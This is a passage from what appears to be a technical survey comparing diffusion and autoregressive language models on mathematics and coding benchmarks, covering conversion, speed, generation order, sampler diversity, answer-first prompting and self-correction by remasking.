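| MBPP | 57.8% | 63.6% | 58.0% | 79.2% |
| Average, including general tests | 63.9% | 63.3% | 67.1% | 77.1% |

The iLLaDA base model has a slightly higher overall average, but that lead comes from the general tests. On the four mathematics and coding tests, it scores higher only on GSM8K, and its average is about three points lower.

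After instruction tuning, iLLaDA scores 19 points below Qwen2.5 on MATH and HumanEval and 21 below it on MBPP. Nie and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reinforcement learning, which Qwen2.5 had and iLLaDA didn't. That is plausible because the base models' scores are so close, but they haven't yet tried reinforcement learning on iLLaDA. They also note that the comparison isn't fully matched.

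### Converting an autoregressive model

Most developers now avoid the cost of training from scratch by starting with an autoregressive model. For example, LUDI-7B, from *Less Uniform Discrete Diffusion is More Powerful and Scalable* (2026), started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The coding model DiffuCoder-7B started as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, according to *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026).

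*dQwen3.5* (Xue, Rout and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to convert an autoregressive model into a diffusion model. Developers remove the causal restriction on attention, so that each position can also use text to its right, and continue training with the masked loss. An autoregressive model's output at position 5 predicts token 6, and most conversions keep this alignment so that the network has less to relearn. Conversions have used between 65 and 580 billion tokens, compared with 2 to 12 trillion for training from scratch.

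Xue and colleagues converted Qwen3.5 models of four sizes, using 50 billion tokens each. They also tested Dream and a coding version, Dream-Coder, against the Qwen2.5 models that those two came from. The table gives each score before and after conversion:

| Starting model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 35.0 → 8.5% | 17.0 → 5.4% | 22.6 → 28.1% | 17.4 → 22.6% |
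| Qwen3.5-2B | 59.0 → 20.6% | 30.8 → 11.0% | 37.2 → 37.2% | 23.4 → 34.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 85.3 → 57.8% | 49.6 → 25.0% | 59.2 → 54.9% | 40.2 → 44.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.3 → 75.0% | 48.8 → 37.4% | 68.9 → 64.0% | 55.0 → 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Dream) | 79.6 → 74.9% | 40.8 → 34.8% | 55.5 → 44.5% | 64.4 → 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (Dream-Coder) | 78.8 → 72.2% | 37.2 → 29.4% | 59.8 → 65.9% | 68.4 → 62.4% |

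Mathematics scores fell in all twelve comparisons. Coding scores rose in five, fell in six and stayed the same in one. The diffusion models generated one token per pass, so conflicts between tokens generated at the same time can't explain the losses.

The training data probably explains some of these results. Xue and colleagues' mixture was half code and only 15% mathematics, and training for another 50 billion tokens lowered the GSM8K score at every model size. The mixture may also explain the gains in code. An autoregressive model that continued training on it might have improved as much, but the study did not include that comparison.

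Scores also depend on decoding settings. Ye and colleagues reported 57.9% on HumanEval for Dream, slightly above Qwen2.5's 56.7%. Xue and colleagues used the same settings for every diffusion model, and Dream scored 44.5%, 11 points below Qwen2.5.

### DiffusionGemma against Gemma 4

DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison at a larger scale. Google converted DiffusionGemma from the post-trained version of Gemma 4 that has 25 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active for each token. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the conversion used less than 10% as many tokens as Gemma 4's training.

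Training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to restore 256-token blocks of noisy text. It soon did well at short answers but took much longer to learn thinking mode, in which it writes a chain of thought before answering. Its reasoning kept collapsing into repetition. In the second stage, the model generated answers using many passes and received rewards for good ones, while the same updates trained it to reach such answers in fewer passes. The second stage raised its average on LiveCodeBench and a science test by 10 points and increased its output from 5 tokens per pass to nearly 20.

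The finished weights can also write from left to right, one token at a time. That gives a three-way comparison, here with thinking mode on:

| Test | DiffusionGemma | Same weights, left to right | Gemma 4 | Gap between DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 69.1% | 84.2% | 88.3% | 19.2 |
| Putnam (university contest) | 67.4% | 74.7% | 81.0% | 13.6 |
| MGSM (GSM8K in several languages) | 84.8% | 87.9% | 92.9% | 8.1 |
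| HiddenMath (Google's private test) | 80.6% | 85.4% | 87.2% | 6.6 |
| GSM8K | 96.3% | 96.6% | 96.7% | 0.4 |
| LBPP (Python problems) | 81.0% | 86.3% | 89.5% | 8.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 69.1% | 71.4% | 77.1% | 8.0 |
| HumanEval | 94.5% | 98.2% | 98.8% | 4.3 |
| BigCodeBench | 46.0% | 47.7% | 50.2% | 4.2 |
| Natural2Code (Google's private test) | 94.0% | 96.2% | 96.3% | 2.3 |
| Codeforces (contest rating) | 1429 | 1569 | 1718 | 289 |

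DiffusionGemma is behind on every test. The gap is negligible on GSM8K, where all three models score above 96%, and largest on contest mathematics. The gap averages 9.6 points in mathematics and 5.5 in code, excluding the Codeforces rating.

When the model generates text from left to right with the same weights, it recovers about 60% of that gap. So more than half of the loss seems to come from how the model generates text, and the rest from how conversion changed the weights. This split is rough because the left-to-right answers were also longer, and longer reasoning usually helps. They averaged 5,184 tokens, compared with 4,001 for the diffusion answers and 7,207 for Gemma 4's.

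Google gives several reasons for the gap, including the short first stage, a second stage that favoured speed over quality, and design choices inherited from a model built to write left to right. It also notes that the shorter answers lose some of the benefit of long reasoning. If these reasons are right, a better conversion could narrow the gap, but Google didn't test them separately. Allowing more passes wouldn't help much, since the scores level off at around 48 passes per block.

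### How much the extra speed is worth

DiffusionGemma writes 19.74 tokens per pass on average, and a pass takes 13.56 milliseconds on one Nvidia H100 chip, which works out to 1,456 tokens per second. Gemma 4 writes 204 tokens per second on the same chip, or 303 with multi-token prediction, in which a small helper guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them. DiffusionGemma is about seven times as fast as plain Gemma 4 and nearly five times as fast as Gemma 4 with multi-token prediction.

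The gain is possible because a chip serving one user spends most of its time reading weights from memory, whether it computes one token or many. A pass over 256 positions takes only 3.2 times as long as one that writes one token. The advantage shrinks with many users because an autoregressive model can then use each read of the weights for several requests at once. In Google's tests, Gemma 4 overtook DiffusionGemma in total output at around 32 simultaneous requests, although Google hadn't yet optimised DiffusionGemma for serving many users at once.

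Other published speed-ups are lower. Google's release announcement, *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026), gives a speed-up of "up to 4x". *diffusiongemma-26B-A4B-it*, a page from the makers of the serving software vLLM, reports about 1.9 times the throughput of an autoregressive baseline. Such figures depend on the hardware, the baseline and the number of users.

Tokens per second also doesn't account for the length or quality of the answers. At the average lengths and speeds in the technical report, a DiffusionGemma answer with thinking takes about 2.7 seconds, while Gemma 4 with thinking and multi-token prediction takes about 24. Turning off thinking shortens Gemma 4's answers to an average of 1,816 tokens, which take about 6 seconds. Even without thinking, Gemma 4 beats DiffusionGemma with thinking on ten of the eleven tests in the table, all except LBPP. It leads by 10.9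 points on AIME and by 0.1 on GSM8K.

DiffusionGemma is slightly worse than the version of Gemma 4 closest to it in quality, but a little over twice as fast for a single user. This trade-off is useful for some applications, but it falls short of equal quality at five times the speed.

### Letting an autoregressive mode check the draft

Nvidia has taken a different approach, training one network to write both ways. Fu, Whalen and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion*, add the two losses together:

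$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}}$ is the next-token loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}}$ is the masked loss and $\alpha = 0.3$. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model, keeping the next-token loss raised the diffusion mode's average on mathematics and code from 62.8% to 70.3%. An extra trillion tokens of autoregressive training before the conversion had already added nearly six points, though some of that gain may just reflect more training.

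The finished base models score almost the same whether they generate text by diffusion or from left to right. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared the two modes on six mathematics and coding tests in *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models*. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 70.2% with diffusion and 69.7% from left to right, and the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 64.7% and 64.9%. These results are the best evidence in this section that the two modes are equal in quality.

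The tie ends after instruction tuning, when the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 52.9% across ten tests with diffusion and 55.5% when generating from left to right. On LiveCodeBench problems in C++, it scored 16.3% with diffusion and 21.4% from left to right. iLLaDA also lost the most ground at this stage, so post-training may be the weaker part of current diffusion methods. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* tries to transfer what an autoregressive model learned in post-training by adding the resulting change in its weights to the converted diffusion model.

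A network with both modes can also use self-speculation. The diffusion mode drafts a block of tokens in one pass. In a second pass, the autoregressive mode checks the draft, keeps the tokens before the first that differs from its own most likely choice, and adds one token of its own. Repeating these steps produces the same text as the autoregressive mode would by always choosing its most likely token, so the speed-up doesn't reduce accuracy compared with that mode.

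Fu and colleagues report that their 8-billion-parameter model generates six times as many tokens per pass as the autoregressive Qwen3-8B at comparable accuracy, with four times the throughput on an Nvidia GB200 chip. This is good evidence for equal quality at higher speed, but diffusion only drafts the tokens, and the model's autoregressive mode selects which ones to keep. Fu and colleagues estimate that an ideal sampler using diffusion alone could generate 76.5% more tokens per pass than this combined method, called self-speculation. They call reaching that limit an open challenge, and found that checking drafts with the autoregressive mode worked best in practice.

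Yang and colleagues' own model, Sigma, is a continuous diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. It averaged 71.2% on the same six tests, compared with 69.8% for the autoregressive model it started from, but it needed 256 steps for every 32 tokens to reach that score.

### The largest models and the commercial ones

The broadest comparison is *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, which tested eight masked diffusion models with up to 100 billion parameters on 58 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, reasoning, knowledge, language understanding and agent tasks. Every model ran on the same system with the same prompt templates and strict rules for matching answers. The diffusion models still scored lower than autoregressive models of similar size. Several of the researchers work at Ant Group, which develops the LLaDA2 diffusion models, so they had no obvious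 reason to exaggerate the gap.

The diffusion models that scored closest to their autoregressive rivals used small blocks. The 7-billion-parameter openPangu did best with blocks of four tokens and one token per pass, which gives up almost all of the speed advantage. The researchers attribute the gap to writing tokens independently in the same pass. DiffusionGemma's improvement when writing from left to right fits that explanation, but the losses in Xue and colleagues' one-token-per-pass tests show that it is incomplete. The study also doesn't match training data, so some of the gap may come from how much each developer spent on training.

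Ant Group's LLaDA series is the largest openly available series of diffusion language models. In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) scaled these models to 100 billion parameters, again starting from autoregressive weights. Google later tested the updated LLaDA 2.1 Flash in its faster mode, and it scored 80.0% on AIME 2026 but only 39.4% on LiveCodeBench. DiffusionGemma scored 69.1% on both.

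Google's results for LLaDA 2.1 Flash also include 45.0% on GSM8K and 6.8% on MGSM. These low scores seem more likely to reflect a mismatch in answer format or settings than a real weakness, because the model solves most of the much harder AIME problems, and even the much smaller iLLaDA scored 89.0% on GSM8K after instruction tuning. This makes the model's other scores in that comparison less reliable too.

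Among commercial models, Inception's Mercury 2 has the best published results. Google tested it through its public interface at high reasoning effort and estimated its speed at 600 tokens per second:

| Test | Mercury 2 | DiffusionGemma | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 91.7% | 69.1% | 88.3% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 79.4% | 69.1% | 77.1% |
| Codeforces rating | 1986 | 1429 | 1718 |
| Putnam | 73.6% | 67.4% | 81.0% |
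| HiddenMath | 82.7% | 80.6% | 87.2% |
| Natural2Code | 79.1% | 94.0% | 96.3% |

Diffusion models can therefore do well on hard contest problems. But Mercury 2's size is unknown, so we can't tell from the table whether diffusion matches autoregression for the same resources. Mercury 2 beats Gemma 4 on AIME, LiveCodeBench and Codeforces, which are public, but loses on both of Google's private tests. Mercury 2's training data might have included some of the public problems, or the private tests might suit Google's own models.

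### Is there any sign of better reasoning?

A few results favour diffusion. NVIDIA's model card, *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT*, reports one test on which DiffusionGemma beats Gemma 4. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, DiffusionGemma scored 11.0% without tools and Gemma 4 scored 8.7%. Both scores are low, and on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, DiffusionGemma scored 73.2%, below Gemma 4's 82.3%.

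The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* also includes an example in which both models, with thinking off, had to give an answer before their working. The problem was $7 \times (\sqrt{111 + 10} - 3) - 9^2$, which equals −25. Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the steps and then corrected itself. DiffusionGemma also initially favoured −1, but changed to −25 as it filled in the answer and the working together. The example shows a real difference between the methods, although a user could get the same benefit from Gemma 4 by asking for the working first.

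Fu and colleagues tested whether adding the masked loss improves a model's left-to-right answers, as it might if learning to fill gaps taught the model to plan ahead. With the same number of training tokens, adding the loss raised the average over ten tests from 72.5% to 72.6% for a base model and from 63.2% to 63.6% for an instruction-tuned one. The tuned model's score rose by 4.2 points on LiveCodeBench and fell by 2.4 on HumanEval. At this scale, the masked loss did no harm, but the results show no clear improvement in reasoning.

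The strongest evidence for diffusion comes from a coding model that has a closely matched autoregressive counterpart. In *Stable-DiffCoder*, Fan, Heng and colleagues (2026) trained an unfinished checkpoint of the 8-billion-parameter Seed-Coder on 1.3 trillion more tokens as a block diffusion model, using Seed-Coder's architecture, data and training pipeline. They report that the diffusion model beats the autoregressive Seed-Coder on almost all coding benchmarks, both before and after instruction tuning.

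They chose blocks of only four tokens because random masking over long stretches can reward answers that contradict the visible text. Take the training text "a = 1, b = 2, a + b = 3; a = 3, b = 4, a + b = 7". If the masks cover everything between "b = 2" and the last "a + b =", along with the final 7, the visible text implies that the answer is 3, but the loss rewards 7. Small blocks avoid this by keeping the text to the left intact. In experiments at 2.5 billion parameters, models also learned new material best when they were trained from left to right first and then switched to diffusion, much as Fu and colleagues found.

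Stable-DiffCoder suggests that training with some masking can produce a better coding model. But its autoregressive twin went from the same checkpoint to a final tuning phase, so the diffusion version may have had more training in total. Stable-DiffCoder also writes four tokens at a time, which makes it close to an autoregressive model, so the result is better evidence for masking as a training method than for generating tokens in any order.

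## Does any-order generation help or hurt in mathematics and code?

On mathematics and code, large diffusion models generate text mostly from left to right, even when other orders are allowed. Letting them fill in the positions of a long answer in any order usually lowers accuracy. Allowing any order only within a short stretch makes little clear difference to the accuracy of a single answer. Any-order generation helps most when the prompt requires the answer before the reasoning.

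### Measuring the order

Kendall's τ measures how closely a model's writing order follows reading order. For a text of $n$ tokens, it compares every pair:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

$C$ counts the pairs whose earlier token came first, and $D$ counts the pairs whose later token came first. Two tokens from the same step count towards neither. "Anna moved to Rome" has four words and therefore six pairs:

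| Order of writing | $C$ | $D$ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, moved, to, Rome | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Anna, to, moved, Rome | 5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Rome, Anna, moved, to | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Rome, to, moved, Anna | 0 | 6 | −1 |

*Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* applied this measure to the 100-billion-parameter LLaDA-flash. Within blocks, τ was above 0.8 for mathematics, reasoning and code, so fewer than one pair in ten was out of order. The model generates the blocks from left to right, so the whole answer is even closer to left-to-right order. τ was lower for agent tasks and language understanding. It also dipped where the text changes function, for example between the working and the final answer, and in the last block, where the model tends to write the end-of-text token first, then fill in the words before it.

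LLaDA-flash started from autoregressive weights, which may partly explain this. Dream also started from them, and *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that Dream's default settings also give a roughly left-to-right order. LLaDA-8B, trained from scratch, behaves very differently when it generates without blocks.

### Starting from the end

In *Early Decisions Matter*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) let LLaDA-8B use its confidence to choose which of its answer's 256 positions to fill at each step. In the first step, it usually put an end-of-text token in the last position. The model then became more confident about positions next to newly written tokens, a tendency the researchers call proximity bias, so it worked backwards towards the prompt, writing more end-of-text tokens. With 128 steps, these tokens filled 145 of the 256 positions on average.

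Accuracy on the GSM8K word problems fell from 46.6% with 32 denoising steps to 32.1% with 64 and 23.3% with 128. With fewer steps, the model has to write more tokens at once, including some ordinary words that leave more room for reasoning.

The first few steps had a lasting effect. The researchers kept the first four steps of runs that had ended in right or wrong answers, then resampled the remaining tokens at random. Accuracy was 69.1% when the steps came from correct runs and 36.1% when they came from incorrect ones. Choosing the first positions at random raised the 32-step GSM8K score to 52.6% but cut the Sudoku score from 71.2% to 48.3%.

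Kim, Choi and colleagues added a small network to choose which positions to fill first and gave end-of-text tokens lower priority early on, which raised the 128-step GSM8K score from 23.3% to 61.0%. In the experiments by Ni and colleagues below, the same model scores 78.6% with blocks of 32 tokens and 256 steps. The two set-ups differ in other ways too, but blocks do keep the model from writing the end of its answer first. Block decoding also needs many steps. With only 32 for the whole answer, it averaged 27.0% over two mathematics tests and two puzzles, compared with 47.6% for the improved free-order decoding.

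Other researchers have found similar problems. Huang, Liu and colleagues report in *Empirical Analysis of Decoding Biases in Masked Diffusion Models* that confidence-based rules favour the boundaries of the text and trivial tokens. *HiLo-RD* (2026) studied 155 problems that a model got wrong with room for 512 tokens but right with room for 1,024. In the shorter runs, the model's attention concentrated near the end of the available space just before it wrote there. The model could recover without more space if the sampler delayed those last tokens.

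### The flexibility trap

Ni and colleagues tested whether free order helps inside blocks of 32 tokens, where the model can't jump to the end. They ran LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream on four tests, writing one token per step. In free order, the models used LLaDA's standard confidence-based sampler. In left-to-right order, the same weights always filled the leftmost mask. These are LLaDA's scores:

| Test | Free order, pass@1 | Left to right, pass@1 | Free order, pass@128 | Left to right, pass@128 |
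|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.6% | 78.0% | 97.0% | 99.0% |
| MATH-500 | 30.4% | 27.9% | 71.4% | 75.6% |
| HumanEval | 40.5% | 34.5% | 67.1% | 83.0% |
| MBPP | 40.7% | 34.9% | 67.1% | 78.7% |

Free-order generation did slightly better than left-to-right generation with one sample per problem, but improved less with additional samples. With 1,024 samples per problem, LLaDA solved 35 of the 164 HumanEval problems (21.3%) only when generating from left to right, and one (0.6%) only in free order. Larger blocks, which allow more freedom in generation order, lowered HumanEval pass@k at 8, 32 and 128 samples.

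Ni and colleagues attribute this to words such as "therefore", "thus" and "since", where several continuations are often plausible and the choice affects how the solution proceeds. When generating from left to right, the model has to choose at that point, so different samples explore different solutions. In free order, it postpones the uncertain word and writes easier tokens further on, which largely determine the word it later fills in. On MATH-500, the entropy at these words was much lower in free order than from left to right, although the average over all tokens was similar.

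The same thing can happen in code. *A Tale of Two Temperatures* (Olausson, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that could use either of two Python libraries, numpy or statistics. If the model writes the function body first, it then has to import whichever library the body uses.

Ni and colleagues also tried other sampling settings. Free order did best at higher temperatures, which make unlikely tokens more common, but its best setting still gained less from extra samples than the best left-to-right setting. A fully random order did not solve this problem, scoring 12.4% on HumanEval with one sample and 64.9% with 128, because the model often had to write a token before it had useful context nearby.

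### JustGRPO

If left-to-right samples cover more solutions, they should also be better material for reinforcement learning. JustGRPO, Ni and colleagues' training method, therefore treats the diffusion model as an autoregressive one during training. For each problem, the model writes 16 answers from left to right and a program scores them. The weight of answer $i$ in the update depends on how its reward $r_i$ compares with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

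$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

Fixing the order lets the method compute each answer's exact probability. The method finds the probability of token $k$ by giving the network the tokens before it and masking all other positions, then multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens. Each token needs its own pass through the network. A faster version runs passes only for the quarter of positions with the highest entropy.

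With 256-token answers, JustGRPO raised LLaDA's GSM8K score from 78.6% to 89.1%. It reached 45.1% on MATH-500, 49.4% on HumanEval and 52.4% on MBPP. In a rerun with matching settings, SPG, which allows any-order generation, scored 86.9% on GSM8K and 41.8% on MATH-500.

The restriction applies only during training. These test scores come from the usual free order within blocks, and the trained model can still write several tokens per step. Its lead over the original LLaDA on MBPP grew from 10.6 points at one token per step to 25.5 at about five.

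JustGRPO's success could come partly from its exact probabilities rather than its generation order. In a test of this, a model trained with one fixed random order, which also gives exact probabilities, reached only 82.2% on GSM8K. So the order matters, but a random order is a weak baseline. DCoLT, which learns its order with an added module, scored 88.1% on GSM8K and beat JustGRPO on HumanEval with 59.1%, though in a different set-up.

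### Is it the order or the sampler?

The strongest challenge to the flexibility trap concerns how LLaDA's sampler chooses tokens. The sampler draws a token at every masked position, keeps the one with the highest probability and discards the rest. *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* (Jeon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) compares this rule with one that first chooses the position with the highest confidence and then draws a token there. Researchers call both rules "confidence-based decoding", and the two are identical at temperature zero.

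At higher temperatures, choosing a position before drawing its token gives very different results from LLaDA's sampler, which draws a token at every masked position and keeps the most probable one. Suppose that $m$ positions are masked and that the most likely token has the same probability $c$ at each. Choosing the position first gives a less likely token with probability $1-c$. LLaDA's sampler keeps a less likely token only if every draw misses the most likely token, which has probability $(1-c)^m$. With $c = 0.6$ and $m = 10$, the probability is 40% when the position is chosen first and about 0.01% with LLaDA's sampler.

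LLaDA-8B shows the same effect on GSM8K. At a temperature of 1.2 and with blocks of 32 tokens, when the sampler chose each position before its token, 36.2% of the tokens were not the model's first choice, compared with 1.1% with LLaDA's usual sampler.

When Jeon and colleagues switched to choosing the position first, pass@k rose to about the left-to-right level on all four tests. The new rule still favours confident positions and can still postpone a word such as "therefore", so postponement is unlikely to be the main cause of the lost diversity. Ni and colleagues tried rules that rank positions by margin or entropy, and these also had better pass@k than the default. These rules presumably avoid the same filter because they rank a position by its whole distribution. Their pass@k was still lower than that of left-to-right generation, so order may have a smaller effect.

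The sampler may also explain free order's small lead at one sample. LLaDA's usual sampler nearly always writes the most likely token, so the table compares almost deterministic free-order answers with more random left-to-right ones. *Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) removed this difference by running LLaDA-8B at temperature zero. It also limited the model to filling positions within a set distance of the leftmost mask. On MATH-500, accuracy was similar whether the model could choose among 1, 4, 16, 64 or 128 positions, and it was higher under each of these limits than when the model could choose any position in the answer.

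### Rules that keep diversity

Olausson and colleagues restore diversity by adding randomness to the choice of which position to fill next, using the same formula as Raajesh and colleagues' training method for puzzles. At a temperature of 1, a position with confidence 0.9 is twice as likely to be filled next as one with confidence 0.45, so the model sometimes fills in an uncertain word early.

This rule nearly matched left-to-right pass@k for LLaDA and Dream, except for Dream on HumanEval. It didn't fully close the gap for LLaDA-2-mini or SDAR, which started as autoregressive models and had much less diffusion training. The result doesn't show why diversity falls, because random positions both let the model reach uncertain words earlier and weaken the filter on unlikely tokens.

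Jeon and colleagues outperformed left-to-right generation by changing a single step. Their sampler writes its first token at the most uncertain position, then follows confidence as usual. Among the HumanEval problems that it failed to solve with one sample, it solved 69.7% when given 64 samples, compared with 54.5% for left-to-right sampling. Training on these samples instead of left-to-right ones raised final accuracy by 0.6 to 3.6 points across three reinforcement learning methods and four tests. However, one of the methods, JustGRPO, reached only 81.1% on GSM8K with left-to-right samples in this set-up, so it's unclear whether the gain would hold at the 89.1% level.

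### What pass@k leaves out

Ni and colleagues' argument also relies on pass@k as a proxy for what reinforcement learning could achieve. But a solution that appears once in 1,024 samples will rarely turn up in a training group of 16. On mathematics tests that check only the final number, a few of those rare successes may be lucky guesses. Lucky guesses are less of a concern for the HumanEval result, because programs have to pass tests.

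Olausson and colleagues found that training with a sampler that has better coverage doesn't reliably produce a more accurate model. They trained LLaDA for 72 hours with each of three samplers. On GSM8K, training with a version of their rule that generates several tokens at once completed about 44,000 steps, compared with 21,000 for left-to-right sampling, and the resulting model was at least as good. But an ordinary confidence threshold often led to similar final accuracy despite its worse coverage.

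Olausson and colleagues sampled repeatedly and counted a problem as solved if any sample was correct. To solve more than 70% of MATH-500, they needed about 4,000 passes per problem with their faster rule and 8,000 with left-to-right generation. When they took the most common answer instead, left-to-right generation did better, because the faster rule's more diverse samples agreed less often.

The models also learned from text that people wrote to be read from left to right. Experiments by Kim, Shah and colleagues with shuffled web text suggest that such text is easiest to predict in roughly that order. The flexibility trap may therefore result more from the training text than from free order itself. Left to right isn't the best order for all mathematics, since long addition works better starting from the lowest digit.

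Order can also matter because a model's predictions aren't fully consistent with one another. Yao (2026), in *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models*, found that LLaDA 2.1 assigned different probabilities to the same text when only the order in which its tokens were revealed changed. A new order can therefore make some answers more likely and others less likely, even with a sampler that doesn't filter tokens.

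### When the prompt asks for the answer first

When a format puts the conclusion before the explanation, an autoregressive model has to write its answer before any of the reasoning, while a diffusion model can leave the answer blank and fill it in later. *Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by prompting LLaDA-8B, Dream and the autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B for the same content with the reasoning first and with the answer first.

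On GSM8K, asking for the answer before the reasoning lowered LLaDA's accuracy by about 2 points, to roughly 55%. Dream lost 46 points, and Qwen lost 67, falling to about 23%. The paper calls Qwen's 67% drop relative, but its figures fit percentage points better. Dream was initialized from autoregressive weights, and its large loss suggests that this preserves some dependence on reading order.

To see when each part of an answer appears, the researchers built ReasonOrderQA, a set of 1,000 problems. Each hides three or four numbers in a passage of about 1,000 tokens and asks for the result of a formula. They also varied LLaDA's decoding order:

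| Model and order | Reasoning first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, margin decoding | 74.7% | 60.0% |
| LLaDA, confidence decoding | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| LLaDA, lowest entropy first | 60.4% | 54.5% |
| LLaDA, random order | 60.1% | 51.1% |
| LLaDA, left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8% | 29.4% |

Confidence decoding delays hard answers because the model assigns them lower confidence. On average, LLaDA finished writing the answer at step 10 of 256 for $X + Y + Z$, step 63 for $(X + Y) \times Z$, and step 203 for $(X - Y \times Z) \times W$. When decoding from left to right, it always finished between steps 10 and 14.

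Decoding order explains only part of LLaDA's robustness. Even when it decoded from left to right, with the answer written before the reasoning, LLaDA beat Qwen by almost 18 points. Confidence decoding added another 10 points. The masked positions after the answer may give LLaDA extra workspace for its calculation, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Qwen was far better when it could reason first, so the diffusion model's advantage depends on the required format. The study didn't include a modern reasoning model, which could work through the problem in a separate chain of thought and then write its reply with the answer at the top.

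Yu, Fu and colleagues identify two conditions in which the advantage weakens. The first is when the answer looks no harder than the steps that lead to it. On $X + Y - Z$, the model committed to answers early, and accuracy stopped improving after about 20 steps, at around 55%. The second is when the output is long. With room for 64 tokens, LLaDA's internal predictions contained nearly all the hidden numbers within 11 steps. With room for 256, this took up to 87 steps, and accuracy was lower. Delaying the answer also doesn't help when the problem is too hard. On the formula with four numbers, LLaDA got one of 109 problems right.

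### Answers that come before their reasoning

Any-order generation can also produce an answer before the reasoning that appears above it. Yeom and colleagues recorded when LLaDA-8B generated each token in its responses to 1,069 GSM8K questions. When the prompt asked only for a final-answer sentence, the answer came before most of the reasoning in 15.9% of responses. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the share to 24.5%.

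Restricting generation to within 16 positions of the leftmost mask raised accuracy from 76.9% to 82.5% with the first prompt and from 74.3% to 83.2% with the second. With the first prompt, this restriction corrected 59.5% of the wrong responses in which the model had generated the answer early, and 16.4% of the other wrong responses.

On MATH-500, the effect depended on the preset length of the answer. The table shows how much of LLaDA-8B's reasoning came after its answer in free order, and how many points it gained from staying near the leftmost mask:

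| Preset length in tokens | Reasoning written after the answer | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 80% | 9.3 |
| 512 | 77% | 8.1 |
| 768 | 46% | 1.2 |
| 1,024 | 2% | 0.4 |

In short outputs, LLaDA often generated its answer and then filled the remaining space with reasoning that could no longer change it. Dream generated only 1 to 2% of its reasoning after the answer at any output length, but it still gained 2 to 5 points.

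This qualifies the claim that diffusion models reason before they answer. In Yu, Fu and colleagues' own MATH-500 runs, LLaDA finished its answers between steps 49 and 73 of 256, depending on difficulty, which is early even for the hardest problems. Yeom and colleagues found a similar median with 512 tokens, 23% of the way through. Confidence decoding can delay an answer when the model's confidence in it is low, but it doesn't help when that confidence is high too early.

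A controlled test showed that the timing of the answer matters. Yeom and colleagues turned 640 word problems into multiple-choice questions and reserved one position for the answer letter. They blocked that position until about halfway through the run. As a control, they instead blocked a reasoning token that the model would have written equally early.

| Model | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
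|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream | 55.8% | 69.7% |

The reserved position made all three models answer unusually early, so the gains may be smaller in ordinary text. On HumanEval and MBPP, staying near the leftmost mask made no measurable difference. In code, the whole function is the answer, so there is no short final answer for the model to decide separately.

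These results matter for anyone who reads a model's written reasoning to learn how it reached its answer. Yeom and colleagues warn that this reasoning may not show what the model had already fixed when it wrote it. Unlike the finished text, the record of unmasking steps shows which tokens were already visible. But an early answer isn't necessarily a guess, because each pass uses the whole question and the network may have worked out the answer internally over several passes before any readable reasoning appeared.

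## Can diffusion models correct their own mistakes?

A plain masked diffusion model can't correct a token it has already written. Several methods add this ability, and most raise scores a little. They work best on isolated mistakes and usually leave errors that fit the surrounding text uncorrected.

Each step of masked diffusion only fills in masked tokens and leaves the others unchanged, whereas each step of image diffusion adjusts every pixel. The phrase "iterative refinement" makes this limit easy to miss. Wang, Schiff and colleagues (2025) call it the "failure to remask" in *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling*.

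Take the 4×4 Sudoku from earlier, whose top left corner should be 1, and suppose the model starts by writing a 3 there. Eight of the other ten empty cells still follow from the clues, so the next steps can go well. In the last two cells, no digit fits any more. The model has to write something, and if it writes the 3 that belongs in each, it ends with this grid:

$$
\begin{array}{cc|cc}
3 & 2 & 3 & 4 \\
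3 & 4 & 1 & 2 \\
\hline
2 & 1 & 4 & 3 \\
4 & 3 & 2 & 1
\end{array}
$$

Fifteen of the 16 cells are right. The top row, the left column and the top left box each have two 3s and no 1, so the 3 in the top left corner should clearly be a 1. But the sampler only fills masked positions, and none are left, so it can't correct the error.

### Remasking at random

The simplest remedy is to return some written tokens to the masked state while the model generates. Wang and colleagues' sampler, ReMDM, does this without retraining the network. In a step from masking level $t$ to a lower level $s$, it remasks each written token with a small probability $\sigma$ and fills each masked position with probability

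$$\frac{(t-s)+\sigma(1-t)}{t}$$

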